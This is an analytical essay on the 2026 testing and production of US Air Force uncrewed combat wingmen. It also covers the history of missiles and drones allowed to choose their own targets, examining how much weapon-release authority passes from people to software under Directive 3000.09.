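General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's YFQ-44A in October, according to *USAF Orders Both General Atomics’ FQ-42 And Anduril’s FQ-44 Into Production* (Trevithick, 2026). The Y marks a prototype, and the production versions are the FQ-42 and FQ-44. On these flights, software took over the flying. Each jet's flight software works the controls without a person on the ground steering it (FlightGlobal, 2026).

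Mission autonomy followed in February 2026. Collins Aerospace's Sidekick software flew on the YFQ-42A on 12 February. Shield AI's Hivemind, which had already flown the X-62A in its dogfights, flew on the YFQ-44A on 24 February. Both companies told FlightGlobal that their software could run on either jet because it follows a common government standard for connecting mission software to aircraft. Test results from one jet would apply less readily to the other, since the two airframes are very different.

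The first tasks were modest. A Collins manager said Sidekick was focused on "aviating and navigating" and would soon be put to tactical uses. Shield AI said Hivemind had handled mission changes in mid-flight and shown "initial operational behaviours", but that phrase doesn't specify which decisions the software made.

FlightGlobal expected the first version of the mission software to receive orders from pilots, send back sensor data and handle air-to-air weapons. It also listed "targeting" among Hivemind's future functions. This could mean that Hivemind will point a radar at an aircraft the pilot has chosen, or that it will choose the aircraft. The weapon's category under Directive 3000.09 depends on which meaning is correct.

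The Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme next began flights with inert weapons, as the U.S. Air Force announced in *Collaborative Combat Aircraft program progresses through deliberate weapons integration testing* on 23 February 2026. DefenseScoop's *Air Force begins adding weapons to CCA drone flight tests* identifies the load as an AIM-120, a medium-range air-to-air missile, on the YFQ-44A. Engineers used these flights to check the jet's structure, airflow and handling, as they would for a crewed fighter. The missile never left the aircraft, so no weapon decision passed to software.

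In early April, airmen from the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit flew several YFQ-44A sorties from Edwards Air Force Base in California. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) notes that the airmen were not engineers or test pilots. The sorties tested whether a military unit could deploy the jet and keep it flying, which the makers' own flights could not establish. The software gained no new function in these flights either.

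In July, the Air Force described a longer exercise for which the same unit took the YFQ-44A to Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. Airmen refuelled the jets, loaded them with inert AIM-120 missiles and relaunched them, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026). The jets also flew in the same airspace as crewed aircraft.

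The service's operational testers watched the Creech exercise. Their commander, Brigadier General Jesse Friedel, said in MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise* that such exercises let his teams gather data for fielding decisions "well ahead of the normal process". This early data is useful because operational testers usually arrive after the design is fixed. But the Experimental Operations Unit's job is to work out how to use these aircraft, so its airmen will know the jets' quirks better than the squadrons that eventually receive them. Their success therefore overstates how well an ordinary squadron would do.

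### The crash in April 2026

On 6 April a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company corrected the software, reviewed the accident with the Air Force, and announced on 21 May that YFQ-42A flights had resumed.

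The error was in flight autonomy, the first function handed over to software and the one an official might have considered settled. The mission software, a separate program, was not involved.

General Atomics has decades of experience with autopilots, its president, David Alexander, said in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026). The company's standard autopilot has flown close to 700,000 sorties on slow, long-endurance drones that do little hard manoeuvring. The wingman needed a new autopilot that could make sharp turns without overstressing the airframe, and by June the new one had flown only about 43 times.

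After one crash in 43 flights, the upper limit on the crash rate is about 11 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. The 700,000 earlier sorties do little to lower that figure because they tested different software on different aircraft. Not all of the 43 flights count as tests of the corrected version either, because the correction changed the calculation that had failed.

Weight and balance also change whenever a jet burns fuel or drops a missile. A careful team would repeat the relevant flights with several loads, including one where the jet has released a missile from one side and still carries another. The team would also check the autopilot's protections against overstress with these loads, because a protection that uses the wrong weight may set the wrong limits.

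Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter programmes, said in Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight* that the crash validated the choice to "accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". He has a point, because a fault that only costs money when a drone crashes over the desert might kill someone if it happened beside a crewed fighter. Engineers would also learn slowly if the programme avoided every possible crash.

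The approach works best for obvious faults. A jet that crashes after take-off gets a safety review the same week. But software that confuses two types of aircraft at long range in haze may go through every exercise without anyone noticing, in which case the risk stays in operations instead of moving to testing.

### The first missile firings

The U.S. Air Force announced on 15 July 2026 that a YFQ-44A had fired an AIM-120 over the Mojave Desert. The target was "digital", existing only as data. A spokesperson confirmed in Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026) that the missile was inert.

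The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes the steps that led to the shot. The test team first flew the aircraft with inert missiles, then checked the data link between aircraft and weapon, and then tested in simulation whether the aircraft carried out an operator's commands precisely. This order allowed the team to discover a faulty command link before using a missile with a rocket motor.

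According to Anduril's account in TWZ's *YFQ-44A Fury Fighter Drone Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (2026), the jet took off from Edwards, its software received a target track, and an operator tasked it with engaging the target. The software therefore started with its target's position, much as the AlphaDogfight programs did.

The firing showed that the missile separated from the aircraft without disaster, that the command reached the aircraft, and that the aircraft carried it out. It also gave engineers real measurements to compare with their models. But one successful shot is very little evidence about the failure rate, since a rate of 39 per cent would still be possible even after six.

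The firing did not show whether the jet can find an aircraft with its own sensors, tell an enemy from a friend, or pick the right target out of several. The target was digital, so it had no paint, heat or radar reflection to misread, and the missile had no physical object to hit. This was reasonable for a first shot, which should isolate the launch from everything else that could go wrong, but it would be a mistake to cite the shot as proof that the wingman can fight.

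Anduril called the YFQ-44A test "end-to-end", and the manager of the F-15EX's first missile shot used the same term in 2022, but the two tests began at different points. Defense News' *Eagle II gets its claws* (2022) reports that the crewed F-15EX found a real target drone with its own sensors, tracked it and fired an AIM-120D. The Air Force followed the missile until it was satisfied, then ended the missile's flight early. The YFQ-44A's test began later in the chain, with a track that the software had received. A reader who sees "end-to-end" in a test report would therefore need to check where the test began.

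The YFQ-42A followed in November at the Navy's China Lake range in California. It also fired an AIM-120 at a digital target, according to Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition from internal weapons*. Unlike the YFQ-44A, it launched the missile from an internal weapons bay, which General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Complete Weapons Shot Using YFQ-42 CCA* (2026) says makes the jet stealthier and protects its structure. A missile leaving a bay has to clear the doors and the disturbed air beneath the fuselage, so the YFQ-44A's earlier shot could not substitute for this test.

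### Firings in Turkey and Australia

Two other countries had already fired missiles from uncrewed jets at real targets. In late November 2025, Turkey's Kizilelma, made by Baykar, located a jet-powered target drone with its own radar and hit it with a radar-guided missile. In December 2025, Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, made by Boeing, destroyed a target drone with an AIM-120 missile.

According to Boeing, a crewed F/A-18F fighter detected and tracked the target and passed the track to the other aircraft. The uncrewed MQ-28 moved into a firing position and launched the missile after an operator aboard an E-7A, a crewed radar aircraft, authorised the shot. The American tests had not demonstrated this division of roles between two crews and an uncrewed aircraft.

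Baykar publicised the Kizilelma's radar, its missile and the hit, but said much less about who gave the order to fire. A crew on the ground operates the aircraft, so an operator probably gave it. The firing is better evidence of the aircraft's ability than either American shot because the jet's own sensor supplied the track and the target was real. But outsiders can learn less about decision authority from it than from the MQ-28's firing.

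| Firing | Target | Source of the track | Who decided to fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-15EX (crewed), January 2022 | Target drone | The fighter's own sensors | The crew |
| Kizilelma, November 2025 | Jet-powered target drone | Its own radar | Probably a ground operator |
| MQ-28, December 2025 | Target drone | Radar of a crewed fighter | Operator on a crewed radar aircraft |
| YFQ-44A, July 2026 | Digital | A track supplied to its software | An operator |
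| YFQ-42A, November 2026 | Digital | Not stated | A human operator, under programme policy |

Destroying a drone on a range is also an easier test than it may sound. The testers know the target is a drone and have cleared the airspace of anything else, and the drone does not usually shoot back. Neither firing shows what an aircraft would do if an airliner crossed behind the target.

The MQ-28 has since flown with F-35s, F-15EXs and other aircraft in Valiant Shield, a large exercise held in the Pacific from 22 June to 1 July 2026. In AVweb's *Boeing MQ-28 Flies With U.S. Air Force In Indo-Pacific Exercise* (2026), a Boeing executive said the company had proved the aircraft "combat capable". This manufacturer's claim is about the aircraft's ability and doesn't establish what an air force would permit it to do in combat.

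### Orders from a fighter cockpit

A wingman has to take orders from the pilot it flies beside, and the CCA prototypes reached that stage late. By September 2026 the YFQ-44A had flown alongside F-35 fighters, but *Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s* (Newdick, 2026) describes Anduril as still working towards a true teaming demonstration. Flying near a fighter shows that the two can share airspace, but it doesn't require the uncrewed jet to interpret the pilot's orders.

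In the October demonstration, the pilot of an F-22 fighter sent broad instructions to a single YFQ-44A, whose software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks, according to ExecutiveGov (2026). This matches the "manoeuvre" row of the wingman table, where the pilot gives the order and the aircraft picks the path.

It is hard to tell how much the software decided because, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*, the Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres, the combat tasks or the software. Broad instructions can leave an aircraft different amounts to decide. "Fly to this point and circle" leaves it little beyond its route, while "keep enemy fighters out of this area" might leave it to judge which approaching aircraft matters most.

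The October flight was the first of its kind for a CCA, but F-22 pilots had already commanded the MQ-20, an older General Atomics jet used as a stand-in, in October 2025 and February 2026. According to SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots In US Air Force* (2026), the pilot used a tablet in the earlier test, while in the later one government software ran directly on the F-22. In May 2026 General Atomics announced that an F-35 had also controlled an MQ-20, through a satellite link. Much of what the teams learned about radios and cockpit displays should carry over to the CCA, because those parts belong to the fighter.

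In November, Hivemind flew several CCAs in formation for the first time and had them carry out tactics for fighting beyond visual range, according to *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026). With more than one aircraft, software can take over some of a flight leader's work, such as deciding which jet goes high and which goes wide. It could also divide the targets among the jets. For example, a pilot might approve an attack on four enemy fighters and leave the software to assign one to each jet. Directive 3000.09 would probably still call that semi-autonomous, because the pilot would have selected the four fighters as a specific target group.

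On 3 December, Trevithick and Altman (2026) reported in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* that two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s had flown about 1,785 miles from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, the programme's first large exercise. The reporters inferred that crewed aircraft had escorted the jets, because civil aviation rules tightly restrict where uncrewed aircraft may fly.

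The Air Force had published no results by then, but Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett of the Experimental Operations Unit had said in September that, for the first time, the unit would run parts of the CCA attack chain live and the jets would join crewed fighters in a combined offensive mission. He wanted to learn whether "the button I push to say 'target'" works and whether pilots come to trust the aircraft.

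Bartlett's first question is easy to score, but trust is harder because pilots can trust the aircraft more than the evidence justifies. Helfrich says pilots new to the CCA wanted to control everything it did and see every piece of information. "And as they got more comfortable," he says in *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development* (Seck, 2026), "they're like: 'Nah, I don't need to see that.'" They may have been right, and an overloaded pilot is not a safeguard. But a pilot who stops checking the aircraft's identifications has also transferred authority over part of that function, without a new test or anyone's formal approval.

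### What the Air Force reserves for people

The Air Force said of the July firing that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons." Only a human operator decides whether to release a weapon, and the operator keeps command of the aircraft at all times. The February statement on inert missiles contains a similar assurance, so the policy has been consistent throughout the weapons tests.

In the same July statement, General Dale White, who manages the Pentagon's critical weapon programmes, said the tests showed that CCA can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". Both claims can be true if they refer to different steps. A person would approve an attack on a particular target, and the aircraft would then do the rest, such as flying to a good launch position and releasing the missile at the right moment. Directive 3000.09 allows a semi-autonomous weapon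 to carry out those later steps.

White's phrase would also fit a broader permission. A pilot who sets the parameters as "any fighter inside this box for the next ten minutes" has defined them, just as a pilot who designates a single aircraft has. Only the Air Force's other sentence rules out that reading.

The reservation covers only the release of the weapon. If a pilot approves shots based solely on the software's identifications, the Air Force still keeps its promise, even if a third of those identifications are wrong. Evidence about the "identify" row therefore matters even if the "approve" row never changes.

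An operator who commands the aircraft at all times needs a working link to it, which an enemy can jam. The Air Force could improve the link, fly a crewed fighter closer to the aircraft, or allow the aircraft, for a short time after losing contact, to attack a target that a person has already approved. It has not chosen among these options in its published statements on the firings.

The reservation is a "foundational principle" of the programme, in the statement's words, rather than a legal barrier, and the Air Force could revise it. However, letting the aircraft select its own targets would make it subject to the senior review.

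### What the production order settled

On 16 June 2026 the Air Force ordered both designs into production, four months ahead of schedule. By then the prototypes had flown and the YFQ-44A had carried inert missiles. The YFQ-42A had resumed flying less than a month earlier. The first missile firing did not take place until July, according to Stassis (2026) in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*.

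According to the Air Force, the award meant that the two designs "meet rigorous mission requirements and are ready for full-scale manufacturing". A production order mainly concerns readiness for manufacturing. By placing one, the service certifies that it considers the design stable enough to build and worth the money. The claim about mission requirements depends on what those requirements were, and they cannot have included a successful launch from either aircraft.

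Trevithick describes the programme as still deep in development when the order was placed. Anduril said its first production aircraft would support "continued testing, validation, and, ultimately, operational fielding". Some of the aircraft bought early are therefore for testing, which helps explain the timing of the order, since hundreds of realistic trials require more than a handful of prototypes.

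The Air Force has not yet chosen its mission autonomy software. In February, Helfrich said the coming choice would cover both aircraft and software, but by June the service had separated the two. It gave Anduril, Collins and Shield AI contracts for the first of two six-month rounds of competition, and expects to choose a primary software supplier by summer 2027. For six years it can also buy licences from any of six approved companies.

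Factories are building the aircraft before anyone has settled how they will behave tactically. Two airframes and three funded software programs already make six possible combinations, each with its own handling and faults, and every major update adds another version to test. An official who approves the FQ-44 for a task in 2028 will need evidence about the FQ-44 with the software it carries then, and results from a 2026 prototype running a competitor's software will be of limited help.

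Separating the software from the aircraft lets the Air Force replace a poor program without scrapping the jet, and avoids dependence on one company for both. It also lets the aircraft's role grow without any visible change to the aircraft. FlightGlobal expects later generations to do more than the first. An existing jet could gain a new weapon function overnight through a software update, so the approval process has to track the software rather than the individual aircraft.

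Payment may also shape the software. The Air Force will pay the full licence fee only for a capability that meets operators' needs, and their feedback and the software's combat performance will affect the amount. This gives companies a good reason to listen to pilots. But pilots tend to dislike interruptions, and software that requires confirmation of every doubtful identification will interrupt them often. Unless the Air Force also scores how well the software detects when its identifications are uncertain, the fee could reward software that requests confirmation too rarely.

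General Atomics calls its June award an "EMD-Lite and Production" contract. The first round of the senior review comes before EMD, the formal engineering and manufacturing development phase. The Air Force describes the jets as semi-autonomous. If it uses the word in the directive's sense, they are exempt from that review, and a purchase of this size can go ahead without any senior official having considered whether the aircraft should select a target.

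The order also left funding unsettled. For 2027, the Air Force requested $996.5 million to buy CCAs and another $150 million towards purchases in 2028. The House's defence policy bill would cut the programme's research funding by nearly $137 million. At the end of November, General Atomics was still building aircraft with its own money "as the government's funding plans mature". The Air Force still expanded its planned fleet. In June it spoke of more than 150 combat-capable aircraft by the end of the decade, and by October it wanted 500 by 2032 and eventually 1,000.

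Those numbers put some pressure on decisions about authority. A squadron with dozens of uncrewed jets and few pilots to direct them will want the jets to do more by themselves, and officials who have spent billions will find it awkward to report that the software is not ready. But the aircraft are also useful in roles that need no new permission. A jet that carries extra missiles for a human pilot to fire, or flies ahead with its radar on, would justify much of its cost under the current policy.

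### The X-47B, which never received a strike role

By contrast, the US Navy's X-47B performed impressively in demonstrations but did not lead to a purchase. Northrop Grumman built two of these tailless, uncrewed jets to test whether such an aircraft could operate from an aircraft carrier. On 10 July 2013, one of them landed twice on the USS *George H.W. Bush* off the coast of Virginia, catching the arresting wire each time. In April 2015, an X-47B became the first uncrewed aircraft to refuel from a tanker in flight.

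In these landings, software performed one of the hardest tasks in flying. The deck moves, the landing area is short, and a small error can kill people on board the ship. On a further approach that July day, the X-47B detected a fault in its navigation computer and diverted to an airfield on shore, where it landed safely. For a flight function, detecting that the aircraft was no longer fit to attempt the deck landing is nearly as valuable as a third success.

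The X-47B was a demonstrator, and although its bays were large enough for bombs, the Navy never had it drop one. Even after the carrier landings, a strike version would have needed sensors, a way to identify targets and a long series of weapons tests.

The Navy planned to follow it with an operational aircraft for surveillance and strike, but the plan stalled over the aircraft's role. Some in Congress and the Pentagon wanted a stealthy, long-range bomber that could get through strong air defences. The Navy's requirements favoured a cheaper aircraft, mainly for surveillance in less dangerous airspace, with a light strike capability. The two designs would have differed in shape, engine and price, so the dispute had to be settled before the purchase.

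In early 2016 the Pentagon settled on a third option, an uncrewed tanker, which became the MQ-25. The carriers' F/A-18 fighters were spending much of their flying time refuelling other fighters, and a tanker would free them for combat and extend their range. The Pentagon chose the tanker because of cost, disagreement over the earlier mission and the pressing need for refuelling, not because of the X-47B's flying record. The X-47B had made it more credible that an uncrewed aircraft could take off from a carrier, land on it again and fly steadily close to other aircraft. A tanker has to do all of these things, but it never has to choose a target.

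## Phasing in the attack role

By the early 1980s the US Navy had a missile that could search for a ship and attack it without further orders. In the more than 40 years since, armed forces have seldom let weapons choose targets over wide areas.

### Three stages of attack authority

Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, sorts guided weapons by how much a person has settled before launch. Robert Work was US deputy secretary of defense when he oversaw some of these programmes, and his categories suggest three stages of authority:

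| Stage | What the person knows at launch | What a test has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Completing an attack: a person picks the target and the weapon follows and hits it | Which object the weapon will hit, and roughly when | The weapon keeps to that object when others cross its path, and gives up safely if it loses it |
| Choosing within limits: a person approves a type of target in a small area | That such targets are there, but not which ones the weapon will hit | The weapon tells the approved type from everything else likely to be in the area, and stays inside it |
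| Searching widely: the weapon hunts over a large area or for a long time | The type of target and the outer limits, but perhaps not whether any target is there | The weapon attacks nothing when no valid target is present, in all the conditions it could meet |

The oldest of these permissions is to complete an attack. In May 1943 American aircraft began dropping the Fido torpedo, which detected the noise of a German submarine and steered towards it. The missiles that uncrewed jets have fired in tests since 2025 had the same limited role.

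The CBU-105 bomb, which US forces used in Iraq in 2003, selects its own targets within a limited area. It glides to a group of vehicles and releases 40 small warheads, each of which finds and attacks an armoured vehicle by itself. One bomb covers an area of about 1,500 by 500 feet, or 15 acres if it releases the warheads from higher up. The attack takes seconds, and Work points out that approving each warhead's target would require 40 operators.

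This middle stage includes both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, as Directive 3000.09 defines them. The bomb is semi-autonomous when a pilot drops it on a particular tank column, but a weapon that may attack any tank in a named valley is autonomous, even if the valley is small.

### Brimstone gains a laser

Britain's Brimstone missile received the middle permission and then lost it. The Royal Air Force (RAF) wanted a weapon that could destroy several armoured vehicles in one pass, in any weather, with little work for the crew. According to *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* (Mulholland, 2006), a briefing by an RAF squadron's weapons leader, the crew set the missile's limits by entering the target's position, the points where its radar should start and stop searching, and the distance at which it should destroy itself if it had found nothing. One jet could fire up to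 12 missiles, each of which could search a different patch of ground or, against a column, attack a different vehicle.

In trials during 2005 the RAF fired 22 Brimstone missiles and hit with 21, which gives a 95 per cent upper bound of about 20 per cent on the miss rate. The trials covered stationary and moving targets, single shots and salvoes, so they were reasonable evidence that the missile could hit what its radar had found. They were evidence about the risk to civilian traffic only if the RAF also put ordinary cars and lorries in the search area and counted how often the missile targeted one.

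According to FlightGlobal, Brimstone was designed to attack massed enemy armour, a very different task from fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan. A school bus full of children has much the same radar signature as a pickup truck full of insurgents, according to Defense Media Network's *Dual Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat*. New rules of engagement required a person to watch the attack until impact, so the radar-only missile could not be used.

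According to CSIS, the RAF issued an urgent requirement in 2007 for a laser seeker for the Brimstone missile. With this seeker, an operator could hold a laser on one vehicle and the missile would steer towards the reflected light. The upgraded version entered service in 2008, and the RAF Museum's *MBDA Brimstone* dates the missile's first operational use to 2009.

The upgrade kept the older ability. The manufacturer's data sheet, MBDA's *Brimstone* (2018), still lists "fire-and-forget" among the missile's three modes and advertises operator control as a way to meet restrictive rules of engagement. UST Media reports that British crews over Syria and Iraq used the laser because they had to identify the target visually and lock on before launch.

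Official sources confirm the design, the trials and the later addition of laser guidance. The explanation that rules of engagement forced the change comes mainly from the trade press, although MBDA's sales material is consistent with it. No account suggests that the missile had failed at the job the RAF bought it for. A commander facing a tank column in empty country could permit the radar mode again without any change to the missile, but would first need to know how that mode performs against the vehicles and decoys in use at the time.

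### The anti-ship Tomahawk

The US Navy's Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (TASM) had much wider authority. It was in service from 1982 to 1994, according to *Army of None*, Paul Scharre's book on autonomous weapons. The missile could fly beyond the range of its ship's sensors, so a helicopter or patrol aircraft had to find the enemy first. The ship's crew then launched the missile in the target's general direction. Near the expected position, it began to weave from side to side, searching with its own radar and checking for signals from enemy radars, according to *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, a reference page on the missile family.

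The weapon had to search for its target because ships move. A ship travelling at speed v for time t can be anywhere in a circle of area πv²t². At 30 knots, half an hour after the last sighting, the circle has a radius of 15 nautical miles and covers about 700 square nautical miles. If the sighting was already an hour old when the crew fired, the total delay is an hour and a half, the radius is 45 nautical miles and the area is about 6,400 square nautical miles. Tripling the delay multiplies the search area by nine, and also the number of merchant ships in it if traffic is evenly spread.

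Several missiles flying side by side can cover more of the circle (CIMSEC, 2024). This raises the chance that one of them will find the warship, but it doesn't help a missile distinguish the warship from a freighter.

Bryan McGrath, a retired naval officer who trained on the TASM, told Scharre that it was "a weapon we just didn't want to fire". Scharre writes that the missile could not accurately distinguish enemy ships from merchant vessels. The Navy might have accepted that risk in an all-out war with the Soviet Union, but in a smaller conflict a captain was unlikely to get approval to fire. McGrath also did not want to waste an expensive missile on an area that might contain no enemy.

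*Tomahawk Part 2*, a post on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, gives second-hand results from a 1980s simulation. Of 139 missiles fired, 17 hit the intended ship, 53 hit other enemy ships and 8 hit neutral ones. The results illustrate how a missile's test score depends on which ships it is permitted to attack. The success rate was 12 per cent if only the intended ship counted, against a Navy goal of 90 per cent, and 50 per cent if any enemy ship did. Under either permission, about one hit in ten was on a neutral ship.

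Auditors had raised the targeting problem before the missile entered service. GAO's *Issues Affecting the Navy's Antiship Cruise Missile Programs* (1981) recommended that the Navy set test criteria. GAO also wanted an assessment of how well the Navy could detect, classify and target ships beyond the horizon, since the missile could not be used effectively without that ability.

*Army of None* emphasises the danger to merchant ships in explaining why the Navy retired the TASM. *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force*, Scharre's 2014 article, instead relays officers' reports that nobody had understood how to use the missile, because their ships had no good way to direct its search. The two explanations are compatible, since a poor sighting of the target forces the missile to search a wider area, where it encounters more merchant ships. But both depend largely on officers'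 recollections, and Work confirms only that the Navy never used the missile in combat and no longer has it. The risk of sinking the wrong ship therefore probably contributed to the missile's retirement, but this is not officially documented.

McGrath told Scharre that the feature he most wanted in a future missile was a data link. The Navy has moved in that direction with its next anti-ship Tomahawk. AFCEA's *Tomahawk Cruise Missile Becomes Lead Anti-Ship Strike* (2015) describes a 2015 demonstration in which an aircraft guided the missile in flight to a moving ship. Taipei Times (2025) reported that an admiral expected destroyers to start receiving the new version by late September 2025. DOT&E's *Tomahawk Weapon System (TWS)* reports that the new version had no operational tests in fiscal year 2024, so any operational evidence for that fielding date had to come from earlier years or from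 fiscal year 2025.

### A weapon that passed its tests and stayed on the shelf

In the 1990s the United States developed the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) to hunt mobile missile launchers that fired and then hid. It could fly up to 70 miles, search an area of 62 square miles and destroy whatever matched its library of approved targets. Work writes that tests of LOCAAS succeeded, but that the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially in a wider or longer search.

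The expected number of false targets is roughly the search area, times the number of civilian vehicles per square mile, times the chance that the software mistakes one of them for a launcher. Suppose there are ten lorries per square mile and the software mistakes one in 1,000 for a launcher. In a search of 62 square miles, the weapon would encounter an average of 0.62 lorries that it would mistake for launchers and attack. Doubling the area to 124 square miles would double that figure to 1.24, even though the software is the same. A low error rate per vehicle can therefore still produce an unacceptable error rate per flight, so a test of wide search has to report both.

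A data link would have let a person check each target, but Work says it would have raised the price and given the enemy something to jam. Scharre wrote in 2014 that a newer version then in development included a person in the loop.

Commanders were also cautious because of cost, since a missile that finds no target is lost. An uncrewed jet can return with its weapons and search again the next day. Scharre argues that this changes how commanders could use autonomous search, and it removes one of the practical constraints that limited use of the TASM. The US Air Force's wingmen are reusable in this way, so restraint in their use depends more on the policy that reserves weapon release for people.

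### Where armed forces allowed more

Israel's radar-hunting Harpy drone is the clearest case of a weapon allowed to search widely. The operator chooses the area and the kinds of radar, but does not know which radar the drone will hit, or whether any will switch on. Scharre (2018) classes it as fully autonomous, unlike the supervised systems that at least 30 countries use to defend bases and vehicles.

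Radars are unusually suitable targets for such a weapon because a military radar emits a signal that few civilian objects resemble, and the enemy has to switch it on to use it. Testers can record many radar signals and check whether the drone ignores those from airports and ships. These tests can't account for who will be near the radar during an attack. A radar on a hospital roof emits the same signal as one in a field, so planners have to address that risk by choosing where the drone may attack.

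The US Navy went nearly as far in deep water. In 1979 it fielded CAPTOR, a mine that waited on the seabed, listened for submarines, ignored surface ships and released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. The Navy could trust the mine to select its target largely because there were so few kinds of object for it to choose between. Work considers the risk of a mistake extremely low because there were no civilian objects at that depth and friendly submarines knew where the mines were.

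Even for attacks on radars, some authority has moved back to people. The Harpy's successor, the Harop, has a communications link that lets an operator pick the target. In 2014 Scharre could name no other weapon in use that searched a wide area from the air like the Harpy, although the technology was decades old and not especially sophisticated. He thought armed forces had good operational reasons to prefer a link, since it makes a weapon less likely to hit the wrong target or none at all.

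The American Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM), which can fly up to 500 nautical miles, has a narrower permission than its reputation suggests. *Army of None* works through a simulation video from its maker, Lockheed Martin:

1. A satellite finds a group of enemy ships, and a sailor launches missiles at one of them, a cruiser.
2. The missiles lose their radio link and satellite navigation, and steer around threats that were not on the plan.
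3. One missile's sensors detect five objects. It works out which of them could be the cruiser, given how far the cruiser could have sailed, and three remain.
4. It compares those three with its description of the cruiser, picks one and attacks.

The sailor chose a ship and the missile recognised it, which makes the weapon semi-autonomous under the directive. If the order had been to sink any warship in the group, the missile would have selected its own target within those limits, using the same sensors and software. Lockheed's advertising did little to clarify the difference. Although the missile presumably stayed the same, the company first called it "autonomous", then "semiautonomous", and then dropped both words after critical press coverage.

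Testing for this permission requires a group of similar ships, some of them neutral, with the intended target sometimes absent. 19FortyFive's *The Harpoon Era Is Over* reports that an F/A-18F fired an LRASM in July 2024 during the sinking of the retired USS *Tarawa*. Firing at an old hull in an exercise area is a good test of flight and damage, but a poor test of whether the missile can find one cruiser "within a convoy or busy shipping lane", which is how gCaptain describes its purpose.

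### Ukraine's guidance for the last stretch

Machine guidance is most widely used today in Ukraine, mostly to complete attacks that a person has begun. The operator flies the drone by video and selects a target on the screen. The software stores the target's appearance, finds it again in each new frame, and steers to keep it centred. The drone can then continue without the operator if jamming or terrain cuts its radio link, which often happens just as it descends towards the target.

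The software takes over for the final several hundred metres, according to Litnarovych's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (May 2026). The newsletter Trench Art reports that small short-range drones received such guidance on a large scale in 2025, followed by longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. Ukraine's use of it has grown quickly. In March 2025 Breaking Defense put AI-guided drones at about 10,000, or half a per cent of purchases. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*, more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems are now in use, and the ministry aims to fit every front-line drone with them.

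The benefit is probably real, but its size is uncertain. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from March 2025, gives a success rate of 10 to 20 per cent for drones without the software and 70 to 80 per cent for drones with it. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* reports that an unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters in 2024 that manually controlled drones hit 30 to 50 per cent of the time. CSIS's rate for drones with the software is 3.5 to 8 times its own baseline, but 1.4 to 2.7 times the official's.

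The baselines could differ because of differences in jamming, crews, months or ways of counting. CSIS adds that the precision is "not very high", and that Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a reasonable radius rather than on an exact point. A drone that lands near a truck might therefore be a success in one count and a miss in another. Breaking Defense also reports a three- or fourfold improvement, but its estimates come from Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, so they are not a second measurement. No independent body appears to have published a comparison of the two kinds of drone under the same jamming, and makers of guidance modules have an interest in the higher figures.

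None of the published rates covers hitting something the operator did not select, the failure that matters most in deciding whether to grant authority. A tracker can lose a truck behind trees and lock on to another vehicle when the view clears. By then the operator may have lost the link and be unable to stop the attack. A test would hide the target for a few seconds, drive a similar vehicle across its path, and record how often the drone switches vehicles, stays with the target or breaks off.

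It is harder to tell who chose the target when the drone is long-range. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026), which relays the defence ministry's account, describes drones that navigate by comparing roads, rivers and the shape of the land with stored satellite images. For the final approach, they switch from manual guidance to autonomous control, and the software analyses live video to identify military equipment. The drone is completing an attack if the planners picked a particular building, but it is choosing within limits if they picked an airbase and left the software to find an aircraft there.

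There is much less evidence that drones on either side choose targets without human selection, and for Russia's V2U it comes largely from Ukrainian intelligence. Other Russian drones, like most Ukrainian ones, attack targets that an operator has selected. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, published by the Institute for the Study of War in June 2025, cites the developers of the Tyuvik drone as saying that an operator determines the target before the drone strikes it by itself. Battlefield video can't show whether a drone chose its own target, because a drone following an operator's selection looks the same from outside. It is well established that software completes attacks in this war, and plausible but not publicly proven that it has sometimes chosen the target too.

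### From radars to people

Better recognition software does not by itself make it safe to extend a drone's permission to attack from radars to lorries, and then to soldiers. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) gives a reason for this by separating how complex a machine is from the type of decision it makes. A mine and a toaster both work by a simple switch with nobody supervising, but their risks are very different.

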